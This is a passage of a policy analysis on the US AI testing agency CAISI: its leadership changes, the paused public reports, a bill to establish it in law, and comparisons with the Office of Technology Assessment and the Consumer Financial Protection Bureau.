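CAISI's leadership was much less secure. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. Within days the department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

Accounts of Burns's exit differ on whether he had started the job and on why he lost it. Mitchell's (2026) *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* cites unnamed sources who said he was still going through the joining process when the department picked Fall. Mitchell later corrected the article, which had first described him as leaving CAISI. A department official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials asked Burns to resign as director after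 the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* also attributes his exit to his ties to the company, and reports that he lasted four days.

The Anthropic explanation is probably right, since the administration was then fighting the company in court, but the Commerce Department hasn't confirmed it. Burns listed Anthropic on his LinkedIn profile, so if the White House noticed the connection only after the department had chosen him, the two had hardly discussed the appointment.

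Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. The department gave no reason, although an official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary. In April the department had simply called him CAISI's next director. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna cites public reporting that the White House ousted both men (Khanna, 2026). Accounts of Fall's resignation at the time did not go that far.

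NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became CAISI's acting director as well, three weeks into his main job. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but on 8 November ABC News reported that CAISI, by then called CAISSI, still had none. An acting head who also runs the rest of NIST has little time to argue with the White House about a testing unit, and good reason not to if NIST might lose something else as a result.

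### What CAISI can still publish

CAISI seemed to be gaining importance just before it lost control of its reports. Its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI were a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for speed, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A month later, Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA the final say on covered models.

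On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was one of them, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The report relies on unnamed sources, and the White House replied with a general statement about a "whole-of-government effort". Khanna's letter and later articles also mention the instruction, but they mostly cite earlier press reports and so add little independent confirmation.

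CAISI still publishes some research, so ABC News's description of it in November as having stopped is too broad. On 8 July it published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model. On 23 July it released UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about another Chinese model. The testers set Kimi K3 a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

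Both reports evaluated Chinese models and found that they trailed the leading American ones. An instruction that covered only American models would fit this pattern, though officials may also have decided case by case. Either would hurt American customers, because a bank choosing between two American models learns little from a warning about a Chinese one. The institute's 2024 report on Claude was useful because it covered a product American firms were buying.

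Reports on Chinese models have apparently become narrower as well. Khanna complains that CAISI no longer publishes its findings on their propaganda and censorship. Trump's own AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to research this and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". That wording leaves officials free to publish nothing, and a law that used it would have the same weakness.

Criticism of the halt came from both parties in Congress, and it began earlier than the press has suggested. ABC News says Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, which fits Khanna's letter of 13 August. But a letter from the Republican senator Ted Budd (Budd, 2026) is dated 26 June, less than three weeks after the Journal's report. Budd supported a role for the NSA and asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that its work on security flaws in Chinese models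 had helped American businesses avoid them.

After the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June, the company switched them off for everyone within hours because it couldn't check every user's nationality. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions 18 days later after private negotiations. On 3 August, five Democratic senators responded with a letter asking which agencies judge a model's risk, who makes the decision, and how a company can challenge it (U.S. Senate, 2026). The government had been testing models for national security risks for more than a year, but senators who follow the subject closely could not tell who was in charge of acting on the results.

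### The bill to put CAISI into law

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, has been trying since 2024 to establish the federal AI testing body, now called CAISI, in law. His latest bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, passed the House Science Committee unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would keep CAISI in NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would be its fourth name.

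The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but authorisation only permits spending. A separate appropriations law provides the money each year, and it can provide less than the authorised sum or nothing. For 2026 Congress appropriated up to $10 million. Transformer puts CAISI's actual funds for the year at about $15 million, because CAISI also received a $10 million loan spread over two years. Full funding under the bill would therefore give CAISI about a third more than it has now. At the $200,000 per employee assumed earlier, $20 million would pay for 100 people and leave nothing for computing.

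Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" for all the work the bill assigns to CAISI. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, slightly more than AISI's budget, but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew the right amount. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. The committee's chairman also wanted more money but worried that a larger sum would endanger the bill.

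Transformer gives a different account, citing two sources who said the amendments were never formally introduced because a procedural rule bars such bills from exceeding a spending ceiling, which was then $20 million. Roll Call was describing the public meeting, so it is the more reliable source on what happened there. The rule may still explain why Obernolte gave way so easily.

The cap on experts could do more harm in the long run than the low budget. Congress revisits budgets every year, but it might not amend this law for a decade. If testing needs grow as fast as they have since 2023, a cap that looked generous in 2026 would soon be too low, and CAISI would need a new law to hire more experts.

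The bill also orders a study of whether CAISI should move from NIST to another part of the Commerce Department or become an agency within the department. Some members have discussed moving it to a different department. The Commerce Department exists to promote growth, which can conflict with safety, while the Energy Department has national security facilities and the Defense Department has military experts. Studying a move takes little effort, but moving would take time that a small unit can't easily spare. AISI may be having this problem now.

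*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of Obernolte's AI bills had reached the full House by 17 September. The article dates the committee votes to July, but Roll Call reported the CAISI vote in June, the day after it happened. Obernolte hoped to combine the bills for a vote in December. If that fails, they will lapse when this Congress ends in January.

The November 2026 elections changed the CAISI bill's prospects but left its passage uncertain. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 House seats to 173. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who wrote a companion bill on frontier safety with Obernolte, is reworking that bill and may go ahead without him. A unanimous committee vote suggests that the CAISI bill could pass again under either party. But Trump would still have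 to sign it, and the new majority may want to attach conditions he dislikes.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

A statute would not necessarily have kept CAISI working, as the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment shows. Congress created the office by law in 1972 to give its members expert advice on science and technology. The office produced about 750 studies, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. Like CAISI, it was small and technical and had no power to give orders.

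To protect the US Office of Technology Assessment from political pressure, its founders gave it a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. The board chose which studies to do and appointed the director for a six-year term. This made it hard for one party to take over the office, but didn't stop one party from closing it.

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 after promising to cut the cost of government, and they wanted to start with Congress itself. The Office of Technology Assessment then had about 140 full-time staff and cost about $22 million a year, a tiny part of the federal budget. Critics said its reports often arrived too late to affect a vote and overlapped with other congressional agencies' work. Some conservatives also remembered its studies that cast doubt on President Reagan's missile defence programme. The House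 voted to keep a smaller version, but the final budget paid only for shutting the office down, and it closed at the end of September 1995.

Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so the office still legally exists, with a board, a director's post and a list of duties. But it has had no staff for more than thirty years, and attempts to restore its funding have failed. The Government Accountability Office took on some of the work and created a larger science and technology team in 2019. By then, most of the people who knew how to run the old office had found other jobs.

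CAISI shares the main weakness of the Office of Technology Assessment. Its budget is small and must be renewed every year, so Congress could close it by declining to fund it. CAISI is better placed in one way. OpenAI has publicly asked for it to have more money and support, while the Office of Technology Assessment had admirers but few powerful customers outside Congress. However, relying on the companies it tests for political protection has obvious drawbacks.

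### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress tried to avoid annual budget fights when it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010. Before the financial crisis, seven agencies had shared responsibility for protecting borrowers, and most gave priority to the banks' financial soundness. The law moved their consumer powers and some of their staff into the bureau, which opened in July 2011.

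Few modern American agencies have started with stronger protection than the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It takes its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, up to a cap set by law. Its director had a five-year term, and the president could remove the director only for specific causes. The law also required the bureau to do particular jobs, such as handling consumers' complaints.

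Opponents of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found ways around its independence from the beginning. The bureau couldn't use its new powers over lenders that weren't banks until it had a director, so Republican senators refused to confirm one unless Congress weakened the bureau first. President Obama had to appoint Richard Cordray without Senate confirmation in January 2012. In 2018, under Trump, an acting director who had wanted to abolish the bureau requested no money from the Federal Reserve for one quarter and ran the bureau on its reserves. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the limit on the president's power to remove the director was unconstitutional.

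The cutbacks since 2025 have gone much further. Trump dismissed the director on 1 February 2025, well before his term ended. Within days of arriving, the new acting head, Russell Vought, ordered staff to stop almost all work, and the bureau dropped many of its lawsuits, including one against Capital One. In April it tried to dismiss nearly 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees. In July Congress cut the cap on its funding by almost half.

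But the government hasn't been able to close the bureau. Its staff union and others sued, and in March 2025 a judge ordered the administration to stop dismantling it because only Congress could abolish it. An appeals panel sided with the government that August, but in December the full court agreed to rehear the case. Late in the year the administration also argued that the Federal Reserve couldn't lawfully fund the bureau because it had no profits. The same judge rejected this argument, and in January 2026 Vought asked the Federal Reserve for $145 million.

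The statute thus gave the bureau's defenders grounds to sue, and the delay they won may last until a friendlier president takes office. But it couldn't make a hostile director enforce the law vigorously. The bureau is an imperfect comparison for a testing body, because it fines banks and rich opponents have wanted to weaken it since it opened. A regulator for frontier AI would probably face similar opponents. A unit like CAISI would have fewer opponents, but also far fewer people prepared to sue on its behalf.

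### What the law can hold in place

The two cases suggest that a statute protects some parts of an organisation much better than others.

| Feature | How well a statute protects it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Well | The Office of Technology Assessment is still in the statute book, and the bureau is still open |
| Duties | Fairly well, if specific | Staff could ask a court to keep the bureau's required work going |
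| Appointment rules | Partly | The office's director had a six-year term, but the Supreme Court ended the bureau director's protection |
| Money | Poorly | Congress stopped funding the office and nearly halved the bureau's cap |
| Staff | Poorly | The office lost everyone, and the bureau's staff had orders not to work |
| Attitude of the leader | Hardly at all | Acting heads who opposed the bureau's work have run it twice |
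| Willingness to publish | Only if the duty is precise | CAISI could omit results that it had to publish only "as appropriate" |

Obernolte's bill would mostly secure the first two. That would be a real gain for CAISI, because a commerce secretary could currently close it, or give its work to the NSA, with a memo. Transformer adds that a secure future might help CAISI recruit, since good candidates are more likely to join an organisation they expect to still exist in three years. The bill would not have kept Burns in his job, and it would have prevented the June instruction only if it contained a clear duty to publish.

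Congress could fairly easily require CAISI to publish an unclassified summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days, and to tell named committees in private what it had left out and who had asked for the omission. Officials could still delay a test or choose harmless models to examine, but a committee could notice. After November's elections, some committees will have chairs who are keen to look for such behavior.

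Funding is harder to secure. Even with an authorisation until 2032, Congress could provide no money in any of those six years. The bureau's funding arrangement worked better, and a similar one for AI could charge the largest developers a small fee. CAISI would then be paid by the companies it examines, which is what makes people suspicious of FINRA. A levy fixed by law and collected by the Treasury would reduce this problem, since no company could threaten to withhold its share.

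### Moving closer to the president

Some people think CAISI needs a powerful political backer more than it needs a law. ABC News reports their view that bringing it closer to Trump could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. They can point to Britain, where AISI has had direct access to prime ministers and its budget grew under both parties. Hickey's research on pockets of effectiveness in Africa also supports them, since good organisations there did best when a leader needed them to perform well.

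CAISI's distance from the White House didn't help it in June 2026. It had tested Anthropic's model, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, but Transformer describes the decision on export controls as a contest between people the president listened to. CAISI had the technical answer, but none of those people had to take it into account. A unit that reported to one of them might have done better.

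However, the informal reporting line to a White House office that two unnamed former officials described in November is a poor version of this. NIST would still control CAISI's hiring and budget, so the White House office could influence CAISI's work without having to fund it. An informal line also leaves little record, so if someone removed a finding before publication, a congressional committee would have trouble establishing who had done it.

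Critics quoted by ABC News fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objects more generally that treating model safety as a security matter lets the White House decide in secret and pushes consumer protection and civil rights aside. The selective publication since June gives both worries some support.

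Closeness to a leader also works better when the leader wants the body's results. Burnham asked AISI to publish a frightening letter because he needed it for an upcoming speech. Trump has told voters that he won't stifle AI, and the head of his Super Intelligence Force thinks falling behind is a serious risk in itself. Neither man would welcome a report that an American model was unsafe, however close the testers were to them.

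Lewis's findings also suggest that the next president will be a greater threat to CAISSI if it looks like Trump's own creation. The institute survived 2025 partly because it sat in a dull scientific agency that Lutnick already admired. In January 2029 a new administration may find a centre with "Super Intelligence" in its name and an unofficial channel to the Trump White House, and it could close the centre with only a secretary's signature.

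Within a year, supporters of the closer link could have evidence that the bargain was worth it. The president could request much more than $10 million in his next budget, the department could appoint a permanent director, and CAISSI could publish a critical report on an American model. The first two would be easy for Trump.
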